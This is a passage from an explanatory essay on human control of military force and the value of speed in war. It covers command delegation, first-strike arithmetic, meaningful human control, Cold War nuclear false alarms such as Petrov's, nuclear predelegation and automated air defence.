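# Human control and the military value of speed in the opening stages of a war

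## Why speed is valued at the start of a war, and what human control means

Human control over military force means that people decide whether to attack, what to attack and when to stop, and that they understand those decisions well enough to answer for them. Armed forces have always had a reason to limit this control, because a commander who waits for permission may find that the target has moved or that the enemy has attacked first. That reason is strongest at the start of a war, when a surprise attack can still catch aircraft on the ground. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added to the pressure, because software can now find and rank targets faster than senior officers can review them. Many governments, lawyers and campaigners nonetheless hold that people must keep control throughout a conflict, including its first hours. Whether they are right depends on how much military advantage speed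 brings and how much of the time pressure is avoidable.

### Who decides, and at what level

The release of a weapon follows a long series of decisions. Political leaders choose to go to war and set its aims. Below them, most major armed forces recognise three levels of command, according to *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), an illustrated guide from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Strategic command turns the political aim into military objectives, operational command turns the objectives into tasks, and tactical command directs the units and weapons that meet the enemy. Authority passes from political leaders to senior commanders, then to field commanders, and finally to the operator or machine that strikes. Each point in this chain where a choice is made is a decision level.

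In a hypothetical case, a cabinet decides to defend an ally. Senior command concludes that this requires destroying the enemy's air defences, field command assigns forty radar sites to a squadron for the first night, and an operator decides whether the shape on the screen is a radar. UNIDIR compares the whole process to an iceberg, with the weapon as the visible tip. The comparison fits because an operator who carefully checks all forty shapes has controlled very little if somebody earlier in the process picked the wrong sites.

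Delegation moves authority to a lower decision level, often to a more junior person. In the air war against the Islamic State, US Central Command, the regional headquarters, at first kept the authority to approve strikes with a higher risk of killing civilians. A fleeting target could escape while a request was pending. From late 2015, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), the Pentagon gave more of this authority to the commander of the war, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, while the riskiest missions still needed White House approval.

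US targeting has long used a sliding scale of this sort. Lawfare's *Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* describes how planners score the civilian harm they expect from a strike and send decisions with higher scores to higher-ranking commanders. Governments can adjust the scale. CBS News reported that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive in February 2025 that gave commanders more latitude to choose targets and relaxed the central control the Biden administration had imposed. A government can also use predelegation, which means giving subordinates authority before a crisis, for use if stated conditions arise.

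Authority can move to a machine as well. A system with a human in the loop cannot strike until a person approves that strike, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can stop it. The difference matters most when time runs out. If the person is overwhelmed, the first system does not strike, but the second goes ahead without anyone having reviewed the strike.

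Much military AI has no formal authority. Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets and leave the decision to a person. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz describes a US Army project of this kind called ATLAS. The Army wants it to help vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. ATLAS presents a list of "objects of interest", and the crew chooses from the list and pulls the trigger. Schwarz worries that the machine's pre-selection leaves people only a narrow set of options. If so, part of the decision has in practice been delegated to the machine, even though it has no formal authority.

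### What speed wins

Suppose two sides with equally good weapons and crews have 100 launchers each, and each launcher destroys 0.5 enemy launchers on average. One side fires first and destroys 50. The other side's surviving 50 fire back and destroy 25, so the side that fired first ends with 75 against 50. If both fire at once, each keeps 50. The first-strike advantage is the gain from attacking before the other side does.

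The advantage of firing first depends on how easy the launchers are to destroy. Each side starts with 100 launchers and keeps them all if nobody fires. If each launcher destroys 0.9 enemy launchers, the side that fires first ends with 91 launchers and the other side with 10. If both sides hide their launchers so well that each destroys only 0.1, the result is 91 against 90, a gap that would hardly justify a war. The gap is always 100 × *k*², where *k* is the number of enemy launchers that each launcher destroys.

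In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation of why a government might attack first. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) quotes the book at length. Schelling observed that if one aircraft can destroy 45 on an airfield, catching the enemy's aircraft on the ground can be decisive, while owning more aircraft is only a modest advantage. A government in that position has a motive to attack even if it would prefer peace, because it fears being attacked first. Its enemy can see this motive, and so has a reason to attack even sooner.

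Schelling's historical example was 1914. Railways could carry an army to the frontier in a few days, and a country that mobilised late risked meeting an invasion unprepared. The timetables were so intricate that any pause would have thrown them into confusion. A country that was only taking precautions looked to its enemies as if it was about to attack, because the moves were the same. Russia could have mobilised against Austria alone, which would not have threatened Germany. But it could not convert a partial mobilisation into a full one, so mobilising only against Austria would have left it open to German attack.

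Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), modeled the fear of surprise attack. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h*, being the victim of one −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. If the other side will attack with probability *P*, waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so waiting is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*. As *h* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability above which a government would prefer to strike falls from 50% to 10%.

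Schelling also asked whether suspicion feeds on itself, with each side fearing the other's fear. He found that it does not when both sides calculate calmly and know the odds. Either the basic danger is enough to make one of them attack, or both hold back. Suspicion does feed on itself if people react from nerves, and it can also do so through warning systems. A government that grows more worried will set its system to miss fewer real attacks, which produces more false alarms. That raises the chance that it attacks by mistake, which gives its enemy reason to adjust its own system in the same direction.

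Defenders need speed too, because in a saturation attack the enemy fires more missiles than the defence can deal with in the time available. For example, a ship that detects missiles 60 seconds before impact and needs 10 seconds to shoot down each one can stop six. If an officer takes 5 seconds to approve each shot, the ship can stop only four. In an attack by eight missiles, four would then hit the ship instead of two.

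Over a whole campaign, the usual argument for speed comes from the US Air Force officer John Boyd, who in the 1970s described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. If one side completes the cycle in 10 minutes and the other needs 30, the slower side is always responding to a situation that its enemy has since changed. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, identifies the pursuit of faster cycles as one feature that distinguishes military robotics, and describes a "fundamental tension" between that pursuit and human control. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, predicts that AI will shorten the cycle further and do more of the orienting itself.

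Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* quotes Rupert Jones, a retired British major general, who called war a race to make better and quicker decisions than the adversary. He thought the faster side would probably gain momentum even if its decisions were imperfect. Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu said that insisting on someone in the loop is "a choice to lose" as warfare speeds up.

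That is too strong as a general rule. In the launcher example, haste helps only when launchers are easy to hit, and a fast cycle helps only if the thing observed is really there. But Dear is plainly describing something real in the example of the ship's 60 seconds.

### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase became part of the debate because of Article 36, a British campaign group. In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let such an aircraft fire based on its own sensor data without asking a human, and that this could be entirely legal. Ministers were meanwhile telling Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that this promise meant little as it stood, because even a fully autonomous weapon has its mission parameters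 set by a human.

The group therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks and set out some minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to begin the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the consequences.

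Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with moving human control to the centre of the discussion. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* noted that people using the phrase "meaningful human control" were leaving off the words "over individual attacks", so some might mean control over weapons and others control over their critical functions (selecting and attacking targets). The difference matters because control over a weapon might require only an off switch, while control over individual attacks requires somebody to consider each one, which takes time.

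In its fuller sense, the standard requires that people understand and direct a use of force and be able to stop it, not just formally approve it. The US Defense Department has its own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets the human role vary with the weapon and the situation. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) apply the fuller standard to decision-support systems, where a person always takes the final decision. They argue that if that person has neither the time nor the means to catch a mistake, their approval is a "procedural façade of control".

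### What delegation may lose

The case for keeping decisions at senior levels, or at least in human hands, rests on five things that delegation may lose, though each of them can be disputed.

Some knowledge exists only at the higher levels of command. A battery commander who sees an enemy radar switch on knows that it is a military target. Perhaps only the defence ministry knows that the same radar gives the enemy its warning of nuclear attack, and that blinding it could look like the prelude to one. Applying the law of war also requires this wider view. The law forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and *Proportionality in Military Force* argues that low-ranking soldiers cannot fully judge this because they know too little about the larger attack their battle contributes to. A use of force that looks indefensible to them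 may be justified in the broader plan, and vice versa.

Yet senior people may know less than those on the spot, who can see that the lorry is full of children. They may not even understand their own forces. Schelling, in the passages that Isegoria reproduces, cites the historian Michael Howard on the "bland ignorance" of national leaders in 1914 about the mechanics of mobilisation. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* warns that new technology may move too many decisions up the chain of command, with political leaders bypassing their own staff and undermining local commanders. The right level therefore depends on the question, and senior people should usually judge whether a strike risks escalation, meaning a rise in the violence, scope or stakes of the conflict, but leave identifying what is in the lorry to those on the spot.

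Delegation may also remove a check on errors. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), gives the example of a man firing a rifle who looks like a fighter until somebody looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats. In a hypothetical case where a system proposes 600 targets, 60 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, 12 wrong targets get through instead of 60.

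This only works if the reviewers have something to check against. *Who Holds the Reins*, an essay from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, suggests that oversight may be illusory when the person relies on the same inputs as the machine. Hurried people are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, questions whether human decisions are inherently superior and argues that fast AI-enabled targeting creates the conditions in which direct human control works badly. Dear argued in Computer Weekly that once a machine outperforms soldiers on the tests that the law of war sets, it becomes unethical not to delegate to it.

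That argument seems right for recognising a tank, since anyone can count the errors on both sides. It is much weaker for proportionality because, as Article 36 observed, nobody can say where the tipping point between civilian harm and military advantage lies. The machine's judgements therefore cannot be checked against a known correct answer.

The effect of delegation on restraint is harder to measure. When the Pentagon gave MacFarland more authority, it also began allowing up to 10 civilian deaths in several areas, Military Times reported. Before that, it had accepted civilian deaths only in very limited cases. But the defense secretary had announced a more aggressive strategy in the same period, so we can't tell from this change whether delegation by itself reduces restraint. The limit for some targets had also been as high as 26 during the surge of US troops in Iraq that began in 2007.

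The argument from restraint is more direct with machines. A soldier can decline to fire at a target that the rules permit, whereas a machine fires when its conditions are met. But a frightened soldier may also fire at a target that the rules forbid, and machines do not get frightened. Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot from nerves. A machine would not have those nerves, though a nervous government could still build one that reacts too readily. Schelling called a warning system that its owners adjust towards false alarms the mechanical counterpart of this nervousness.

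Human control also concerns who answers for decisions, in court and at elections. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, argues that as systems become more autonomous, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and responsibility for the outcome becomes less clear. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* raises a similar concern about Svod, a Russian system intended to speed up decisions at lower levels of command. Operators also have a reason to defer to the machine. Amoroso and colleagues note that operators take the blame if they override it and the override goes wrong, but can blame the machine if they follow a bad recommendation. Delegating decisions to junior people raises a different difficulty, because voters cannot remove a lieutenant, even though a court can try one.

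However, keeping the decision at the top does not guarantee accountability. A minister who approves 200 strikes without reading the orders is only formally accountable. If the terms of a delegation were written down, a general who delegates can still be held accountable for them.

Finally, a government may lose the ability to signal, pause or end the fighting. It may hold its fire for a day to show that it wants to talk, or spare one base to show that it is limiting its attacks. If junior commanders or machines keep striking, the enemy sees no pause. Human control still matters after the first hours mainly because someone must be able to make a ceasefire hold.

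Procedures can take this ability away without anyone intending it. Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, in the extracts on Isegoria, describes bombers that take off on a warning and fly towards their targets to avoid being caught on the ground by an attack. If their commanders recall them, they return with tired crews and little fuel, less ready for war than before they left. This makes stopping dangerous and puts pressure on leaders to go on. Schelling contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union apparently avoided any drastic alert, possibly so as not to make matters worse.

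Enemies can misread even a clear signal, as the Freeman Spogli Institute's essay points out, so control at the top does not ensure that they will understand the message. A force that moves only on orders from the top is also useless if the enemy kills the leaders or cuts their communications, which is the main argument for predelegation. Machines might be easier to stop than people, because one command could halt a thousand drones before word reached a thousand platoons, if the signal gets through and somebody has kept the authority to send it.

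### Where the time pressure comes from

How much control is possible depends largely on how much time people have and what limits it. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. Inherent scarcity comes from a deadline set by physics or the enemy, such as the arrival of a nuclear missile, which typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Induced scarcity comes from a deadline that a force sets for itself by choosing a faster pace, as when commanders expect reviewers to keep up with the rate at which software proposes targets. Reviewers who miss that kind of deadline only fall behind schedule.

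Induced pressure on one side creates inherent pressure on the other. When one side chooses a faster pace, its attacks come faster, which sets a deadline for its enemy. An arms race in speed can therefore leave both sides with less time and neither with an advantage.

Governments can also ease inherent pressure, but they have to do it beforehand and pay for it. Schelling proposed building forces that survive an attack, such as missiles in submarines or hardened silos, so that a government with a doubtful warning could take a few minutes to check it. In the launcher example, this is the move from 0.9 to 0.1. If neither side can gain much by going first, he wrote, both can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." Faster software is a less certain remedy. Amoroso and colleagues argue that the time AI saves in detecting an attack may be used up in checking whether the AI is right.

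Where people review targets one at a time, simple arithmetic gives the time they have:

review time per target = reviewers × minutes worked ÷ targets

Ten people working 10 hours have 6,000 minutes in total, or 10 minutes for each of 600 targets. If software raises the number of targets to 6,000 and nothing else changes, they have one minute for each. To get back to 10 minutes, the force needs 100 reviewers, or it can keep its 10 reviewers and spread the work over ten days. When the pressure is induced, the force can take the ten days.

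Ten minutes is also generous, because it allows no time for meals, briefing superiors or arguing over hard cases. If two people must examine every target, each has only five minutes per target. One commander who reviews all 600 targets in the same 10 hours has one minute for each. If the staff send up only the 30 most dangerous, the commander has 20 minutes for each, enough to ask a question and wait for the answer. But the person or system that picks the 30 then has a good deal of power.

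## False warnings of nuclear attack and who may order a reply

A leader responding to a nuclear attack faces one decision instead of 600, but has only minutes to make it and depends just as heavily on whoever chooses which information to pass up. Several times in the Cold War, computers or satellites reported attacks that were not happening, and officers well below the president or the general secretary worked out that the reports were false. These cases, often cited as proof that humans must control nuclear weapons, do support that conclusion, but less directly than popular accounts suggest.

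### How long a leader has

Launch on warning means firing missiles because sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Its attraction is that silos are fixed targets, so a government that waits may lose the missiles in them. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives.

A missile from a Soviet submarine could arrive sooner than the 30 minutes or so that a land-based one took, according to Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators. The president would not get all of the flight time:

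time to decide = flight time − detection − assessment − briefing − sending the order and launching

Suppose that detection takes 2 minutes, assessment 6, briefing the president 5, and sending the order and launching the missiles 10. If the incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the president has 7 minutes to decide. If it comes from a submarine and takes 15 minutes, the other steps alone take 8 minutes longer than the flight. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, quotes an estimate of three to seven minutes for the president's decision.

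The flight time is inherent time pressure, but much of the seven-minute deadline is induced, because it applies only to a government that intends to launch before it is hit. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Their radars would have detected incoming missiles too late, and they expected enough of their own missiles to survive an attack and retaliate. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

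US war plans came to include an option to launch while an attack was on its way. The scholar Bruce Blair, whom the National Security Archive cites, thought this option weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation of the attack.

### The alarms of autumn 1979

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined a conference call about an incoming missile. Odom told Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that one of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the country's top general, but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of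 impact was passing. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit.

Odom found it chilling to wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". He wrote that he could have put the president on the line at once, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision. The president would have had more authority than Odom but no more information.

Five weeks later, on 9 November, data from a simulated attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado that assessed missile warnings. Screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a memorandum to Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, but within 60 seconds officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic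 Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and detected nothing, although the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

Brown wrote that a conference of duty officers and more senior staff judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. At either point, a real salvo of land-based missiles would have been more than 20 minutes from landing, though submarine missiles might have been very close. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him.

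Accounts differ on whether the alarm reached the nuclear forces. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered them to a higher alert level. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that the launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, while Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, says bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown had the best access to the facts, but he had a reason to reassure the president. His version and Forden's can both be true, since a crew can receive a warning without going to a higher alert level.

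The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. By his account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November, but Forden places that day's alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and both the hour and the numbers better fit an alarm in June 1980. If Gates was right about what happened, the adviser closest to the president was ready to recommend retaliation, and it was lower-ranking officials who doubted the warning.

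### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. This timeline combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the one Brown gave Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Time after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles |
| 18 seconds | The number rises, and soon reaches 200 |
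| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | The conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

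The alert lasted longer than a real missile's flight, but doubts arose well before it ended. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts rejected the warning within minutes: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false warning. NORAD continually sent the other posts test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was randomly replacing zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were transmitting. Engineers added a software check to catch a repeat, but when the fault came back on 6 June, the check failed to detect it and SAC's crews started their engines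 again.

Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the false warnings had in no way brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war, and Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses their findings to reject the claim that it nearly happened. GAO, the audit office of Congress, told a committee in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements concern different things, since a reaction can be as limited as starting a bomber's engines. A commander can reverse that step, and the senators thought SAC's commander needed the authority to take it quickly. Launching a missile would have required many more decisions by senior people.

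That division of authority seems sensible, as long as the enemy does not mistake the reversible step for the start of an attack. When journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a US defence official would not rule it out.

The military afterwards accepted some delay in alerting its bombers. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted them on any indication of attack, but now usually had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

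### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden explains that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite's sensor. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the monitoring bunker near Moscow. He later said that his team spent 15 seconds in shock, and he reached his decision in under five minutes (*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Peace Magazine, 2000). If the missiles had been real, perhaps 25 minutes would have remained.

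Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He spoke of a gut feeling, but he also had reasons. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that an American attack would begin with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars showed nothing when the missiles should have come into view. The first reason was good, but it depended on how many launches the system reported. If the clouds had caused it to report 300 launches instead of five, the same reasoning would have suggested a real attack.

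Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. But Peace Magazine says that an alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff, and an article on armscontrol.ru considers this possible because Petrov recalled the General Staff calling him for information. He probably told Moscow how to interpret the alarm rather than hiding it.

A different report from Petrov would not have triggered a launch by itself. According to Podvig, once officers had validated an alarm, the General Staff would set up a conference call with the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could issue a preliminary command, which connected the channels that carry a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even after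 confirmation, the leaders could choose not to respond.

Petrov may well have prevented a preliminary command, as Chatham House suggests, at a time when Soviet relations with Washington were very bad, but the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. The Soviet system did not need to fire before the warheads landed, so its leaders had time to find out whether a warning was false.

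### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict behind these arrangements the always/never problem. Nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Most measures that help with one requirement make the other harder to meet.

Suppose three officers can launch a missile, and each has a 50% chance of surviving a surprise attack and a 1% chance of acting without authority. If any one of them can launch alone, there is an 88% chance that at least one survives to retaliate, but also a 3% chance of an unauthorised launch. If all three must act together, the risk of an unauthorised launch falls to one in a million, but the chance of being able to retaliate falls to 12.5%. These figures assume that the officers' chances are independent, which would not be true if they were in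 the same bunker. Podvig writes that Soviet designers considered this kind of trade-off when they studied how many people should take part in the decision. They wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

Those who wanted nuclear weapons always to be usable when needed feared decapitation, a first strike that kills the leaders before they can order a reply. President Eisenhower responded with predelegation: from 1957 he approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and there was no time to reach the president. Later presidents kept versions of this policy. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that presidents up to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Predelegation made killing the president less useful to an enemy, but a commander who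 cannot reach Washington has to judge whether the conditions apply, and might be relying on a false warning.

Electronic locks made it harder to use nuclear weapons without authorization. A weapon with such a lock, called a permissive action link, will not arm until somebody enters a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe, where a rogue officer or an ally's troops might otherwise have used one. If only the president has the code, an attack that kills the country's leaders leaves the weapons unusable. If commanders have it too, the lock protects against their subordinates but not against them. US missile submarines went without these locks throughout the Cold War because they might lose contact with Washington. They relied instead on a requirement that several officers act together.

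The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate in case an attack destroyed its leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors that, once switched on, monitored Soviet soil for nuclear explosions. If the system detected explosions and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. A rocket in flight would then transmit the launch order directly to the missile silos.

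Accounts differ on whether Perimeter could ever have fired without that official. Podvig writes that Soviet planners in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would activate in a crisis and announce to the enemy. The documents show that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated that way. If so, Perimeter was a form of predelegation in which machines checked the conditions but a person still had to assess the situation. It may have made launch on warning less tempting, because leaders who expect retaliation to follow their deaths have less reason to hurry. The risk is that the few people left in the bunker would have had almost no independent information with which to check the machine's conclusion.

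### The torpedo on B-59

The Soviet navy may have delegated more control over its nuclear weapons than it intended. Podvig notes that in the early decades, ships' crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes when they sailed, and Soviet weapons did not yet have blocking devices. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers found the submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the heat on board was extreme.

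Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard the submarine, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after consulting the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface. His account gave rise to the story that Arkhipov saved the world by refusing his consent. Other veterans of the mission doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order. In 1997, Arkhipov said the danger came later, after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby. A captain could have taken that for an attack and dived. Accounts also differ on whether the officers could fire without an order from Moscow.

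Historians have little evidence beyond these late recollections, so not much should rest on the details. If Orlov was right, delegation both created the danger and ended it. Moscow could not reach Savitsky to restrain him. He was restrained by a fellow officer who happened to be aboard and who was not junior, though he ranked far below the political leaders.

### What the escapes prove

The false alarms on record are weak evidence that human judgement reliably stops such alarms from becoming wars. We only have cases that ended well, and if one had ended in nuclear war, there might be nobody to write the history. Four escapes are also too few to show that the system was safe. Even if each of the alarms of 9 November, 3 June, 6 June and 26 September had carried a 20% chance of war, the chance of escaping all four would have been 41%.

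These false alarms also happened in peacetime, when it was easy to be sceptical. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 and the first half of 1980 officers held 147 conferences, or about two a week, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a serious false alarm in any week, and that a real attack always sets off an alarm. If the chance of an attack that week is one in 50,000, an alarm has about a one in 1,000 chance of being real, but if a crisis has raised the chance of attack to one in ten, the same alarm has about an 85% chance of being real. The political scientist Scott Sagan criticised Brown's confidence in "human safeguards" on related grounds, arguing that officials might have been jumpier if the alarms had come at a time of serious tension.

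It is also unclear how much credit people deserve for rejecting these alarms. In the American cases, officers compared one machine with another. An automatic rule to act on a warning only if a second kind of sensor confirmed it would have rejected the November and June alarms, and a rule to wait for radar would have rejected Petrov's. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) reports that Petrov believed some of his fellow officers would have announced an attack. If he was right, having a human in the loop was not enough, because the outcome depended on who was on shift.

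An automated check requires someone to think of the right rule before the failure happens. Engineers wrote a check specifically for the fault of 3 June, and it failed three days later. Officers at the Pentagon needed no such rule to find it odd that 220 missiles had supposedly landed without an explosion. People seem most useful against errors that designers did not foresee, provided they have independent information and a few minutes to use it.

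The same point applies to AI in early warning. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer cannot tell from a system's high accuracy in tests whether a particular alarm is one of its rare mistakes. Machine-learning systems also make perceptual errors that a person would easily avoid, and an officer often cannot find out why the system produced its result.

### Why a government might automate anyway

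A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader can make the threat believable by handing the decision to a machine, which would act regardless of the consequences. They tested this idea with surveys of British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO not to intervene. Depending on the version they read, the warning was an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat, or a nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

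Explicit threats were more credible than ambiguous ones and made respondents more willing to give in. All three studies found some, though inconsistent, evidence that automation added to this effect. Among the public, automated threats also increased support for military spending compared with ambiguous threats. Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but members of Parliament did not.

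These surveys measured how people react to a described threat, not how often an automated system would fail or how ministers would behave in a real crisis. But they do identify an incentive that people who argue for human judgement tend to miss. The threat is more credible because the leader has given up the ability to stop, which deliberately weakens "never". Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but they warn that adversaries may want them.

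### What the nuclear powers have promised

The major nuclear powers seem to agree that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Amoroso and colleagues (2026). The United States made its commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar pledge that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

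As of December 2026, no treaty makes these statements binding. A posture review states one administration's policy, and one of the two presidents who made the joint statement has left office. US senators have put a clause on nuclear use in their defence bill.

Russia joined neither statement. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. The doctrine therefore permits launch on warning, which the Soviet Union had avoided. Podvig cautions that Russia may have chosen this wording to keep an attacker uncertain, since the reasons for waiting have not changed.

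The promises also differ in what they cover. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the US review also included the actions that inform that decision. Amoroso and colleagues note that nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to detect launches, spot preparations for them or select a response. A government could keep the narrower promise and still let software produce all the information the president sees. The errors in 1979, 1980 and 1983 were all in the warnings, and a president with seven minutes would have had little chance of finding them.

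## Air defence crews with seconds to decide, 1988 to 2026

An air defence crew may have even less time than a president warned of a nuclear attack. If a missile travels at one kilometre a second and the radar picks it up 60 kilometres away, it arrives in a minute. The incoming missile imposes this time limit, so air defence has the strongest case of any military task for letting machines fire by themselves. Armed forces accepted that case decades ago. Their automated systems have since destroyed missiles in flight, but crews using such systems have also shot down an airliner and several friendly aircraft.

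### From radar track to launch

The Patriot is a US Army system that defends an area against aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Its radar scans the sky, and its computer classifies each object by its flight path and other characteristics. The computer's conclusions appear as icons on a screen in the control station, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew compare the result with other information, such as reports from battalion headquarters, and check whether their rules allow them to fire. Once launched, the interceptor tracks its target with its own radar, and the crew can still abort it in flight.

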